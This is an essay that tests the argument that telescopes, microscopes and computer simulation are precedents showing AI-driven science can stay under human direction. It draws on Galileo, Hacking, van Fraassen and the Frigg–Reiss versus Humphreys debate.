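# Telescopes, computers and automated laboratories as precedents for AI in science

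## The argument from instruments and the worry it answers

Scientists have worked through machines since Galileo turned a telescope on Jupiter in 1610. Microscopes, particle accelerators, computers and laboratory robots followed, and each changed what researchers could see, calculate or test. People who make the argument from instruments hold that science kept serving human purposes through all these changes, and infer that it can continue to do so when artificial intelligence (AI) carries out much of the research. They are responding to the worry that AI could weaken people's control over science until research continues without regard to what anyone needs or wants to know.

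### A culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the general form of the worry. It offers two reasons why the economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people. An economy needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second, unplanned influence has the greater effect, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it.

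For culture, they borrow from the theory of cultural evolution, which treats ideas, habits and beliefs as variants that compete and spread. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. Useful variants, such as recipes, crafts or ways of settling quarrels, often spread because the communities that had them did well. Harmful beliefs spread too, but the harm was limited because a belief that wrecked its community tended to disappear along with it. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture moved but didn't remove that limit, because culture still could not spread without people. AI, in their view, is the first technology that could "gradually replace human cognition in all roles it plays" in cultural evolution. A variant could then spread among machines while doing nothing for people, or while harming them.

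Kulveit and colleagues offer one early case of what they see as a cultural strain that persists because machines reproduce it easily. "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona, surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies turned out to adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is at best a partial example, since the persona first spread because people found it fascinating. Their claim about culture is mostly about what AI could do, and it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on observed cases.

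Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly enough to include science, since their definition covers beliefs, practices, values, and all art and media. A science consists of beliefs about the world, practices for testing them, values about what counts as good evidence, and a literature that passes all this on to the next generation. Kulveit and colleagues only remark that similar arguments could apply to research, without working out the case, but the extension is easy to make. A line of research depends on people who find it worth their time: students who join, funders who pay, and colleagues who read the papers and argue. It shrinks when enough of them lose interest or become afraid.

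Unlike most of culture, science has to survive experiment, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls nature honest because the physical world does not set out to deceive the person studying it. This protects the truth of results but not their relevance, so an automated science could be right about everything it covered and cover nothing that mattered to anyone. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly and never explains why. Someone would still have to decide what to ask it and what its answers mean for people, and a society that relied on the oracle could not carry on without it.

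### The reply, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the sceptical reply to this worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines already mediate most science.
2. Science that works through machines still serves human purposes.
3. AI is one more such machine.
4. So AI need not cut the link between science and human purposes.

*Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, a Scientific American opinion article on the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, makes a plain version of the argument from instruments. Both prizes honoured work connected with machine learning. The article points out that transistors earned a Nobel Prize in 1956 and that nobody now thinks about them while using devices that contain billions, and it predicts that AI tools will fade into the background in the same way. It adds that AI depends on data from physical detectors that people must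 build and repair, and that people will go on asking questions that an AI cannot. The last point is the weakest, because even Heidari and Mohseni, who want people to keep control of research, accept that AI can surface candidate questions faster than any human team. A stronger claim is that people will still decide which questions to pursue.

Krauss's *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) provides the best numbers for the first premise. It examines 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that had won a Nobel Prize in science by 2022. All the Nobel discoveries used what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument, and 62% of the 761 used statistics. The Nobel result is partly true by definition, because Krauss counts mathematics as such a method. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes therefore qualifies, though it involved no observation or experiment. Krauss provides stronger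 evidence with the narrower finding that centrifuges, X-ray diffraction and spectrometers each played a part in at least a tenth of the major discoveries. Famous discoveries are also not typical of science as a whole. On everyday physics, the physicist Iulia Georgescu writes in *Science Needs Scientists* that almost no advance in the field now happens without some form of computer simulation.

The second premise is harder to interpret, because "serves human purposes" could mean that people benefit from the results or that people steer the work. The two usually go together, but a population might receive excellent medicines from a research system over which it had no say. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about whether people steer the work, and about the benefits only insofar as they depend on that steering. The reply can answer their worry only if its second premise is about steering too.

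Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Kulveit and colleagues already grant something like the first two, since they accept that earlier technologies left people indispensable, but they deny that AI belongs in the same class. An instrument here is a device or procedure that extends observation or calculation and whose output a person uses. The third premise is, in effect, that AI still fits this description. There is also disagreement about whether the reasons for believing the second premise still hold once AI does the work.

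The conclusion is also modest. "Need not" allows that AI might cut the link, and Kulveit and colleagues claim only a serious risk that it will. The two positions conflict when someone uses the history of instruments to argue that the risk is small.

### Seven steps of research and three parts of the link

To compare a telescope with a language model, one needs a common list of what research involves. The one used here has seven steps:

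1. Choosing a question: deciding what is worth finding out.
2. Proposing a hypothesis: suggesting a possible answer.
3. Designing a test: working out which observations would count for or against it.
4. Collecting data: making those observations.
5. Interpreting results: saying what the data show.
6. Judging their worth: deciding whether a finding is sound, important, or good enough to act on.
7. Using them, whether in a treatment, a technology or further research.

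This is a working division for the comparison, and other authors divide research differently. Heidari and Mohseni follow a standard taxonomy of contributor roles, and their first phase, conceptualization, covers both the question and the hypothesis. Separating the two is useful because a machine can do one without the other. King describes an "AI scientist" as a system that forms hypotheses, works out their consequences, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its beliefs. That loop begins after someone has chosen a field of inquiry and ends before anyone uses the answer.

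The link to human purposes is how people steer science, and it has three parts. People choose the questions, they judge the results, and research depends on them, so it stops or changes course if the people doing it refuse, lose interest or disagree. This division, too, is made for the comparison. The first two parts are deliberate and match steps one and six. Dependence on people runs through all seven steps and is the scientific counterpart of the unplanned influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

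Heidari and Mohseni use "human direction" to cover the first two parts, and they split it between two groups. They say funders, institutions and the communities that research affects should decide the goals and uses of research, while researchers should decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. So the "people" in "people choose the questions" are seldom a single group with a single purpose.

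People can choose a question even when machines influence the choice. Krauss (2026) argues in *Discovery tools* that tools shape which questions scientists can even formulate, and the ten instruments and methods that contributed most to Nobel discoveries support this. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge to get past the limits of the ultramicroscope. Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by their electric charge, partly to get past the limits of the ultracentrifuge. If such influence broke the link, it broke long ago, so the first part of the link should require only that people make the decision.

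### One antibiotic, from question to patient

The antibiotic zoliflodacin illustrates the steps, and the record of its development is fairly complete. The question that eventually drove that development was how to treat gonorrhoea that resists existing drugs. The non-profit Global Antibiotic Research & Development Partnership (GARDP, 2025) puts new gonorrhoea infections at more than 82 million a year. It reports that ceftriaxone is the only recommended treatment left and that resistance to it is now appearing too.

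The research began with a broader question, however, and the data came before any hypothesis about how a drug might work. Scientists at the drug company Pharmacia screened compounds against whole living bacteria to see which had an effect, and found QPT-1. Morgan, Lipka-Lloyd and colleagues (2023) recount in *A 2.8 Å Structure of Zoliflodacin in a DNA Cleavage Complex* that researchers learned only afterwards that QPT-1 blocks two enzymes bacteria need to manage their DNA. Zoliflodacin is derived from QPT-1, with an added ring and a fluorine atom.

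The work by Morgan and colleagues is a good example of steps four and five. They grew crystals of the drug bound to DNA and one of the enzymes, and collected X-ray data at Diamond Light Source in Britain. The resulting structure has two drug molecules lodged in the cut DNA, where they physically prevent the strands from rejoining. The drug also binds to a different part of the enzyme than the quinolones, an older family of antibiotics, which largely explains why it works on bacteria that quinolones no longer kill. The researchers could not have seen any of this with their own eyes, but they worked out what it meant for resistance.

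Testing in patients required other human decisions. GARDP ran the final trial with 930 people at 16 sites in five countries, and chose places where gonorrhoea is common and groups that trials often neglect, including women, adolescents and people with HIV. One dose of zoliflodacin cured 91% of those who took it, against 96% for the standard treatment, HealthDay (2025) reported. In December 2025 the US regulator, the FDA, judged this slightly lower figure good enough for a new kind of drug that patients can swallow, and approved it for people aged 12 and over who weigh at least 77 pounds (35 kg). The developers also chose to restrict the drug to gonorrhoea, so that bacteria have fewer chances to become resistant to it. Thailand approved it six months after the United States, according to GARDP.

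Zoliflodacin fits the argument from instruments comfortably, since machines did essential work at several steps while people chose the aim and judged the outcome. A less comfortable episode in its history shows the third part of the link. The drug had a successful first trial in 2014, but its owner, AstraZeneca, dropped it because the company was moving away from this whole class of medicines, according to a case study by GARDP (2025). AstraZeneca handed its antibacterial projects to a new firm, Entasis, in 2015, and a US government institute sponsored the second trial. According to GARDP (2026), the organization's founding in 2016 then made late-stage development possible. The science had not changed in the meantime. The work stalled because one group of people lost interest, and it resumed because others cared. Dependence on people therefore means that somebody's wishes can stop or restart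 research, but it does not guarantee that research serves patients.

### What would count as a break

AI will differ from earlier machines in many ways, but most of these differences don't affect the comparison. It would fail if AI took over a step of research that no earlier machine had taken over, or if AI removed a part of the link that every earlier machine left intact.

The first kind is rarer than it may seem. A laboratory robot called Adam, which King and colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, proposed hypotheses in yeast genetics before today's language models existed. Adam chose experiments to decide between rival hypotheses, carried them out, interpreted the data and updated the odds on each hypothesis. An AI system that does the same in 2026 may do it far more widely and far better, but it is not the first. A system that chose which questions matter would be more clearly new, but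 King still rates people above machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

Some authors already see a break with earlier instruments. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, writes that the scientist's role can now shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it, and calls this "a genuinely new situation" in the history of research. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, say that earlier instruments extended perception or sped up calculation, whereas AI is beginning to propose, criticise and revise models. They still leave people to frame the questions and recognise what matters. Both papers therefore describe machines doing the middle of the seven steps and people doing those at either end. After Adam, that is a difference of degree on the first test. It is more serious on the second, because the people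 who do the middle steps are among those whose boredom, doubts or refusal could change the course of the work.

Suppose an AI system had done all the work on zoliflodacin between the choice of disease and the regulator's verdict. AstraZeneca's managers could still have shelved the project, and the FDA could still have rejected the drug, but the chemists and trial doctors would have lost their say. The research would still have depended on people in a few offices. That dependence would end only if nobody could halt the research by withdrawing. Whether people can still do so separates what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls the hybrid scenario, in which machines do part of the science, from the automated scenario, in which they do it alone.

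Scientists can also lose choice and judgment while still appearing to exercise them. Georgescu worries about AI that combines hundreds of sources of different kinds at once, so that the scientist who receives the result can hardly trace how the evidence led to it. She writes that such a tool may increasingly determine what scientists conclude. Heidari and Mohseni write that nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first, so they propose a standard that outsiders can check. It requires a named person to answer for the choice, give reasons for it, and have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. A laboratory would fail this standard if someone signed off every suggestion without being able to say why.

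## Telescopes and microscopes, 1610 to the 1980s

The authority to reject a machine's output is of little use to people who can't check it. Astronomers faced this problem in 1610, when Galileo Galilei, a professor of mathematics at Padua, reported four moons circling Jupiter. Hardly anyone could see the moons with the naked eye, and few people owned a telescope good enough to look for them.

### From Bologna to Rome

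Galileo recorded 65 observations of Jupiter between 7 January and 2 March 1610. He published them on 13 March in *Sidereus nuncius* ("Starry Messenger") (Linda Hall Library, *Galileo Galilei*). The first printing of 550 copies soon sold out (Museo Galileo, *Galileo's Observations*).

In April Galileo took his telescope to Bologna to show the moons to the astronomer Giovanni Antonio Magini and other scholars, but the demonstration failed. Magini's assistant, Martin Horky, wrote to Johannes Kepler, the emperor's mathematician in Prague, that the instrument worked wonderfully on Earth but showed stars that were not there. Horky then attacked Galileo in print. He had also secretly taken a cast of the telescope's front lens, according to Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?*. Some scholars refused to look through the telescope, including Cesare Cremonini, the highest-paid academic in Italy and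 a good friend of Galileo's, according to Wootton's *Galileo's telescopes*.

Kepler first backed Galileo's report of Jupiter's moons without having seen them. His open letter of support, dated 19 April 1610 and printed in May, relied only on Galileo's book. The best telescopes in Prague magnified ten times, apart from one that magnified twenty times but was too dim and blurred to help. In August Kepler begged Galileo for a better telescope, but Galileo made excuses. Kepler finally saw the moons in late August and early September, through a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne, and then backed Galileo again. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, had already seen the moons in May through a telescope he built himself.

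The Jesuit mathematicians of the Roman College came next, led by Christopher Clavius, who had helped reform the calendar in 1582. They used telescopes from Santini and others that their own colleagues made. They saw the moons on several nights in late November, but Clavius wrote even then that they were not sure whether these were planets. On 17 December he confirmed the discovery to Galileo. Biagioli takes that date as the end of the debate, nine months after the book appeared. For about two of those months, Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe. The historian Albert Van Helden, whom Biagioli quotes, called the time Galileo needed to convince reasonable people "astonishingly short".

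Historians disagree about why Galileo's observations were accepted so quickly. Some stress how hard they were to repeat, which makes the speed puzzling. Biagioli argues that Galileo feared others would repeat them too easily and go on to make the next discovery. On this account, he kept quiet about how he ground his lenses and sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him, rather than to astronomers. Santini's success shows that the fear was realistic. Biagioli's claim about Galileo's motive is less certain, since Galileo asked his patrons, the Medici, in May for permission to send a telescope to Prague, though he never sent one.

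### Why people believed the telescope

The easiest way to test a telescope was to point it at something on Earth. In August 1609 Galileo offered the Venetian Senate a telescope that magnified eight or nine times. The senators tried it, gave him tenure and doubled his salary. Biagioli (2011) points out in *Did Galileo copy the telescope?* that they did not care how he had come by it so long as it worked. Anyone who saw a distant ship through the telescope could wait for it to reach port and check, but nobody could check Jupiter this way. To trust what the telescope showed of the planets, a person had to assume that light from the sky behaves like light on Earth, and many scholars in 1610 believed that the heavens were made of a different substance. Horky fully accepted the test on Earth but still rejected Jupiter's moons.

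Galileo also relied on witnesses, but they all looked through the same instrument, so their agreement could rule out that he had imagined Jupiter's moons but not that the lens was flawed. A witness's failure to see the moons proved little either. Magini had poor eyesight, and Galileo warned Clavius that an observer's pulse and breathing could shake the image enough to ruin it. The moons' behaviour over time was better evidence. They changed places from night to night but stayed near Jupiter, whereas a flawed lens should have produced companions beside other bright objects too.

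Observations through other people's telescopes did most to settle whether Jupiter's moons were real. Santini in Venice, the Jesuits in Rome, Thomas Harriot in England in October 1610 and two French observers that November all saw the moons without Galileo's help. Different people had made their lenses, so a scratch or bubble in one would not recur in another.

Agreement between telescopes could still mislead if they all shared a defect. Stars looked like small disks through Galileo's telescopes. Graney and Sipes (2008) found that Galileo measured star positions and sizes to about two arcseconds, which was very accurate for the period, but took the disks for the actual globes of the stars. The disks were an effect of the optics, because light spreads when it passes through a small opening, and any telescope of that size turns a point of light into a disk. The German astronomer Simon Marius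 saw such disks too, but concluded that the stars were too close for Copernicus to be right and that the Sun therefore went round an unmoving Earth, as Scientific American's *Galileo backed Copernicus despite data* recounts. The two men got much the same data from their telescopes, but each interpreted it himself, and both were wrong about what the disks were.

Theory contributed little to the telescope's early success. Galileo said he had worked out the telescope from the science of refraction, but Biagioli finds in his account only a few simple guesses about which lenses to combine. Kepler published his theory of how a telescope forms an image in 1611, after Jupiter's moons had won acceptance.

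### Hooke's artificial organs

Half a century later, the English experimenter Robert Hooke made instruments part of a general account of knowledge. He opens *Micrographia*, his 1665 book of microscope observations, by arguing that human senses miss most of what exists, memory loses things, and reason builds on both. His first remedy is to correct the senses with instruments, "the adding of artificial Organs to the natural". Telescopes and microscopes had done this for sight, and he expected other inventions to do the same for hearing, smell, taste and touch.

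Hooke also wanted remedies for memory and reason, though this is less often remembered. For memory, he planned rules on what to record and how to arrange it. He thought helping reason was the most necessary part of the enterprise and the most hazardous, because a remedy that enlarged knowledge might also make it less certain. The help he proposed was a set of habits, such as comparing reports strictly and deciding slowly. The understanding was to govern the senses and memory as a "lawful Master", without doing their work for them or getting ahead of what they reported. He also asked readers not to rely on his observations if later observers contradicted them.

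Hooke's scheme is close to the definition of an instrument that the argument from instruments depends on. The artificial organ supplies material, and a person orders and judges it. The observer also has plenty to do in this scheme. To see the pores in cork, which he called cells, Hooke sharpened a penknife, cut a very thin slice, laid it on a black plate because the cork was white, and cast light on it through a thick lens. He had first looked at a thicker piece and was unsure whether it had pores.

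### Hacking's grid

The microscope took much longer than the telescope to gain general trust. Hacking, in *Microscopes*, describes an instrument that barely improved after Hooke and became a toy for the rich. Its lenses focused colours at different points and smeared fine detail. Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800 because each observer saw something different in the blur. As late as the 1860s, biologists were arguing over whether certain globules, which the instrument in fact produced, belonged to living matter. Better lenses helped, as did dyes that made transparent tissue visible. The physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how a microscope forms its image only in 1873. The process differs from ordinary sight because the image depends on light that the specimen has diffracted, or bent.

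Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, published "Do We See Through a Microscope?" in 1981 and reworked it as a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. He argued that microscopists learn to see with the instrument by handling things under it. A biologist who pushes a tiny glass needle through a cell wall, presses a plunger and watches fluid come out of the needle's tip has good reason to think that the cell is there. Hacking also argued that theory matters less than philosophers suppose. Before Abbe, people trusted much of what they saw through microscopes despite a mistaken idea of how the image reached them, and they went on trusting it after he corrected that idea.

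Hacking's second argument rests on agreement between instruments that work on different principles. Low-powered electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the electron beam had produced them. He fixed slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, then photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and with a fluorescence microscope, which collects light that the specimen gives off. The dots appeared in the same places. One process depends on electrons passing through the sample and the other on the re-emission of light, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for both to produce the same false pattern. After five minutes with the finished pictures, Skaer was convinced that he had been wrong.

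Hacking's third argument is about the grid itself. The makers draw a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but a dozen kinds of microscope that use different physical processes all show the same squares and letters. Hacking thinks nobody could seriously doubt that the disc has the structure of a lettered grid, because people made it that way.

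### Van Fraassen's reply

Hacking was arguing against Bas van Fraassen, who held in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims only for theories that are right about everything observable. A scientist who accepts a theory need not believe its claims about the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, named after this view, "observable" means observable by people without instruments, in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because a traveller could go there and see them, but a paramecium, a single-celled creature, is not, because nobody can shrink to its size. Van Fraassen says that science does not require belief in paramecia, though he doesn't call such belief irrational.

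The grid was meant to close this gap by shrinking the visible object instead of the observer. Van Fraassen replied in 1985 that Hacking had assumed what he needed to prove. Saying that people made the tiny disc into a grid already implies that the shrinking worked, and Hacking's evidence that it worked includes a look through the microscope. Van Fraassen also argued that agreement between different microscopes is proof only if every persistent similarity must have a true explanation, and he saw no reason to accept that.

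Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, offers an alternative picture of instruments as engines that create new visible phenomena. He compares the image in a microscope to a rainbow, which everyone can see and a camera can record, although there is no coloured arch anywhere in the sky. Someone who sees a tree reflected in water can also look at the tree and check that the two match. A paramecium can be seen only as an image in the microscope, so the observer has to assume that the image matches it.

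Van Fraassen's reply is consistent, but withholding belief in this way is hard to keep up in a laboratory. A microscopist who did not believe in the letter P on the disc in her tweezers would still use it to find her place. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the line between observable and unobservable things depends on the accident that people can change their position but not their size. Van Fraassen says he doesn't much mind if others exempt the optical microscope, provided they draw the line somewhere, for example at the electron microscope. Hacking has the better case on how to tell a real structure from an artefact, which is the question scientists face, though van Fraassen is right that passing such tests does not logically compel belief.

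Both accounts agree that the machine produces an image and a person decides how much to believe, which is useful for the argument from instruments. Hacking's tests also require several machines that work in unrelated ways, a specimen that people can handle, and at least one object whose structure they already know. Whether trained models can meet these requirements is a separate question.

### Away from the eyepiece

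By the time Hacking wrote, microscope users no longer had to look through the tube. Biologists studied photographs, and scanning microscopes built up their pictures on a screen. Hacking notes that computers could remove noise from an image and even restore lost detail. He was willing to call all this seeing, as long as an unbroken physical chain connected the specimen to the picture, so an accurate picture of a cell painted from memory on the same screen would not count.

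Astronomers began using photographic plates in the 19th century. Unlike the eye, a plate can gather light for hours, and by 1883 long exposures of the Orion Nebula were recording stars that nobody could see through the same telescope. For some objects, the plate became the only evidence. An astronomer still had to keep a guide star on the crosshairs by hand during the exposure. At the 200-inch Hale telescope in California, which began operating in 1949, observers did this from a small cage inside the telescope.

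Electronic detectors replaced photographic plates during the 1970s and 1980s. They record most of the light that reaches them, while a plate records a few per cent at best. Observers moved to a warm control room and watched a monitor. Around the turn of the century, large observatories, including the Gemini telescopes in Hawaii and Chile, adopted queue observing, in which astronomers send detailed instructions and need not travel. Observatory staff carry out the instructions on a night when the air is steady enough or the sky dark enough for the project. This wastes less good weather, but astronomers lose the chance to notice something odd during the night and turn the telescope towards it.

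### Who decides where the telescope points

Good telescopes have always been scarce. In 1610 Galileo decided who received one, and Kepler had to wait for a loan. Today astronomers apply for observing time with a proposal that sets out a question, the objects to observe, the hours needed and why a lesser telescope would not do. Panels of other astronomers score and rank the proposals, and the observatory's director approves a programme from the top of the list. Since 2018 the panels for the Hubble Space Telescope have not seen applicants' names. When several countries have paid for a telescope, each may have its own committee and its own share of the nights. Astronomers request several times more time on the best telescopes than is available, so most proposals fail.

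Observatory directors can allocate some telescope time as they see fit. In December 1995 Robert Williams, who ran the institute that operates Hubble, used his share to point the telescope for ten days at a patch of sky that looked almost empty. Several colleagues thought this would be a waste of time. The picture showed about 3,000 galaxies, most never seen before, and Williams made it public.

The telescope clearly influenced what people asked. Before 1610 nobody could wonder why Saturn seemed to have a smaller disc on either side, or why the discs vanished in some years and looked like handles in others. *The Study of Saturn's Rings 1610-1675* (Van Helden, 1970) follows astronomers' attempts to explain this. The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens proposed the ring only in the 1650s. The telescope revealed the puzzle, but astronomers chose to pursue it, thought of the ring, and argued over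 whether it existed. Of the seven steps, instruments took over only data collection, and they did more and more of it over four centuries. People still made the judgments, from Clavius, who saw Jupiter's moons but waited some weeks before vouching for them, to the panels that now rank proposals.

Telescopes also continued to depend on people, though in a different way. Cremonini's refusal to look through one delayed nothing, because Santini, Kepler and the Jesuits wanted to look. A modern observatory needs engineers, operators, funders and astronomers who keep proposing observations. Without new proposals, it would run out of scheduled observations within a season, unless its telescopes survey the whole sky automatically, without a separate request for each target.

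## Computers that simulate and select data, 1940s to 2020s

Telescopes and microscopes extended what scientists could observe, and from the 1940s electronic computers extended what they could calculate. Later, scientists also used computers to sort observations as they arrived and discard most of them. Both uses distanced scientists from their results in a new way, because nobody can follow every step of a large simulation or ever see most of what a particle detector registers.

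### Calculating with random numbers

The Monte Carlo method uses random numbers to estimate a quantity that is hard to calculate directly. A common teaching example estimates π using a square with sides of length 1 and, inside it, a quarter of a circle of radius 1 centred on one corner. The square has an area of 1 and the quarter circle an area of π/4. If someone scatters points evenly at random over the square, the share that lands inside the quarter circle should be close to π/4, so four times that share is an estimate of π.

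A point with coordinates x and y lies inside the quarter circle when x² + y² is 1 or less. The opening digits of the RAND Corporation's 1955 book of random numbers, read two at a time, give ten points that begin with (0.10, 0.09), (0.73, 0.25) and (0.33, 0.76). Eight of the ten lie inside, and (0.76, 0.80) and (0.95, 0.90) lie outside, so the estimate of π is 4 × 8/10, or 3.2. With n points the typical error is about 1.64 divided by the square root of n. Ten thousand points therefore usually give an estimate within a few hundredths of π. Each further decimal place needs a hundred times as many points, which is impractical by hand but easy for a computer.

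The first Monte Carlo programs on an electronic computer modeled the random behavior of neutrons in an exploding atomic bomb. Some philosophers hesitate to call a Monte Carlo calculation a simulation when its subject involves no chance, such as the geometry of a circle.

### Neutrons on punched cards

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested in 1946 that electronic computers could revive statistical sampling, which scientists had largely dropped because it took so long. He discussed the idea with the mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis recalls in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987) that he proposed the name "Monte Carlo" because Ulam had an uncle who borrowed money from relatives to go there. Enrico Fermi had used the same approach in Rome in the 1930s with a small mechanical adding machine,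 and enjoyed astonishing colleagues with the accuracy of his predictions.

Los Alamos wanted to know how neutrons multiply inside a bomb. Physicists could work out the chance that one neutron would hit a nucleus, bounce off, escape, or split the nucleus and release more neutrons. They couldn't combine these chances into an equation for the whole explosion. In March 1947 von Neumann sent a plan for following neutrons one at a time, and Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, reconstruct from surviving papers how it developed into a working program. In outline, it ran like this:

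1. The computer reads a punched card that records one neutron's position, direction, speed and time.
2. A random number sets how far the neutron travels before it hits something. If the number is x, between 0 and 1, the distance is −ln x times the average distance. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.69 of the average, and a draw of 0.1 gives 2.3 times the average.
3. Another random choice settles the outcome, using probabilities that physicists have measured for each material. The nucleus absorbs the neutron, deflects it, or splits and releases up to four new ones.
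4. The computer punches new cards for the results, and these go back in as input.

The program generated its own random numbers by squaring a number and keeping the middle digits as the next one. For example, the square of 1234 is 01522756, so the next number would be 5227.

The program ran in April and May 1948 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer at an army laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, had no scientific credentials but did much of the coding, and she and Metropolis ran the machine. They worked through seven problems and produced more than 20,000 cards. Metropolis later remembered nine problems, but John von Neumann reported seven in a letter written at the time. The first run mostly tested the technique, and a second run that autumn dealt with actual designs for fission weapons.

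People still did a good deal by hand. After each simulated interval, operators sorted the cards and copied or threw some away to bring the number of neutrons back to 100. The team automated this work for the second run. The computer had taken over calculating what a bomb should do under a given hypothesis. In the seven steps, this calculation belongs to designing a test. Here it also replaced data that would have used scarce uranium and plutonium to collect. The physicists still chose which designs to simulate, supplied the nuclear measurements and interpreted the cards.

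They also judged the results and sometimes found them wrong. In February 1949 Ulam wrote to von Neumann that "our electronic computation is wrong in the Problem No. 4" and that they would have to repeat it. Metropolis had traced the mistake. The head of Los Alamos's theoretical division complained that ENIAC was still only experimental, but the laboratory kept sending people to use it.

### The 2009 exchange in *Synthese*

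By the 2000s simulation was routine in many sciences, and philosophers disagreed about whether it had changed the nature of scientific knowledge. Two articles in *Synthese* in 2009 took opposite sides. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, accept that simulation is powerful and will remain in use. They compare it to microscopes and telescopes because it lets scientists study more of the world, and argue that it raises few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replies that it raises several new problems.

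Frigg and Reiss pick out four claims from earlier writers and reject all of them as exaggerated or not new.

| Claim about simulation | Frigg and Reiss | Humphreys |
|---|---|---|
| It creates a parallel world to experiment on | So do other models, and most experiments, such as tests on mice that stand in for people | Agrees, and never held the claim |
| It needs a new theory of knowledge | Its problems are either mathematical or common to all models | It does, because people cannot follow the computation |
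| It needs a new account of how models relate to the world | The symbols in the equations mean what they always meant | Applying a model takes more than giving its symbols a meaning |
| It lies between theory and experiment | Literally false, and as a metaphor it fits thought experiments equally well | Best read as a metaphor, though simulation is still a distinct activity |

Frigg and Reiss separate two questions about the knowledge that simulations provide. One is whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which they regard as pure mathematics. The other is whether the equations describe the real system, which arises just as much when a physicist solves them by hand. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had pointed out that simulations start from theory, often cover cases with little data, and rely on a mixture of approximations and tricks. Frigg and Reiss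 answer that pencil-and-paper models do all of this too.

Their example about meaning is a pendulum with a hinge halfway along its arm. When the hinge is locked, it is an ordinary pendulum whose equation has an exact solution. When the hinge is free, only a computer can work out the motion, but the symbol for the hinge's angle still stands for that angle. They say that if a mathematician found an exact solution next year, nobody would have to rethink how the equation relates to the world.

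If a model worked out on paper disagrees with the data and the algebra is correct, its assumptions must be wrong. If a simulation disagrees, the fault could be in the assumptions or in the method of calculation. Even a simulation that matches the data may do so because two errors cancel. Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem problem, after Pierre Duhem, and usually discuss it in connection with experiments. Frigg and Reiss concede that simulation brings it into modelling in a new way.

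Humphreys states the central objection, that the new methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers had always treated science as something that people do and whose results people know. Even van Fraassen drew his line between the observable and the unobservable at the limits of the human senses. But Humphreys writes that in a growing number of fields there are now non-human authorities on knowledge that are superior to people. This raises the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, which he calls the "anthropocentric predicament".

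The main source of this predicament is epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters to trusting its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of that, given human limits. The telescope and the microscope were opaque to their first users, but only until Kepler and Abbe explained how they form an image. No such explanation would let a person check each of the billions of operations in a large simulation, because nobody lives long enough or thinks fast enough.

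Humphreys draws the opposite conclusion from the pendulum example. If someone found an exact solution, people could follow the reasoning from equation to result, and the opacity would disappear. So the solution would change something that matters, even if the symbols kept their meanings. He also objects to arguments about what people could work out "in principle", because a forecast has to be ready before the weather arrives, and researchers who use large programs have to hand much of their authority to programmers. He grants that nobody in a large research team understands all of its work either, but says that the opacity of computation has a different source. In a team, somebody has followed each piece of the reasoning.

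### Trust without following every step

Later evidence favours Humphreys's view that simulation brought a new problem, because Frigg and Reiss's division between mathematics and modelling has proved hard to keep in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, modellers sometimes choose equations partly so that their errors will offset errors in the calculation, and then no purely mathematical check can show whether the answer is good enough. Winsberg, who wrote the entry, is a party to the dispute, but Frigg and Reiss had conceded that mathematics and modelling can be entangled in this way.

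Philosophers still disagree about when people may trust an opaque computation. Claus Beisbart proposed in 2017 that people may rely on simulations as they rely on their eyes or on what others tell them, so long as everything seems to be working. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado objected in 2019 that such reliance makes sense only if people already have reason not to doubt the source, and that simulations do not meet this condition. Other philosophers base trust on the skill of the modellers. Symons and Alvarado reply that an account of trust must also explain why a scientist with an opaque simulation is better placed than a believer with a mechanical oracle. The comparison is a good one because a scientist needs a record of successful checks, which a believer in an oracle may not have.

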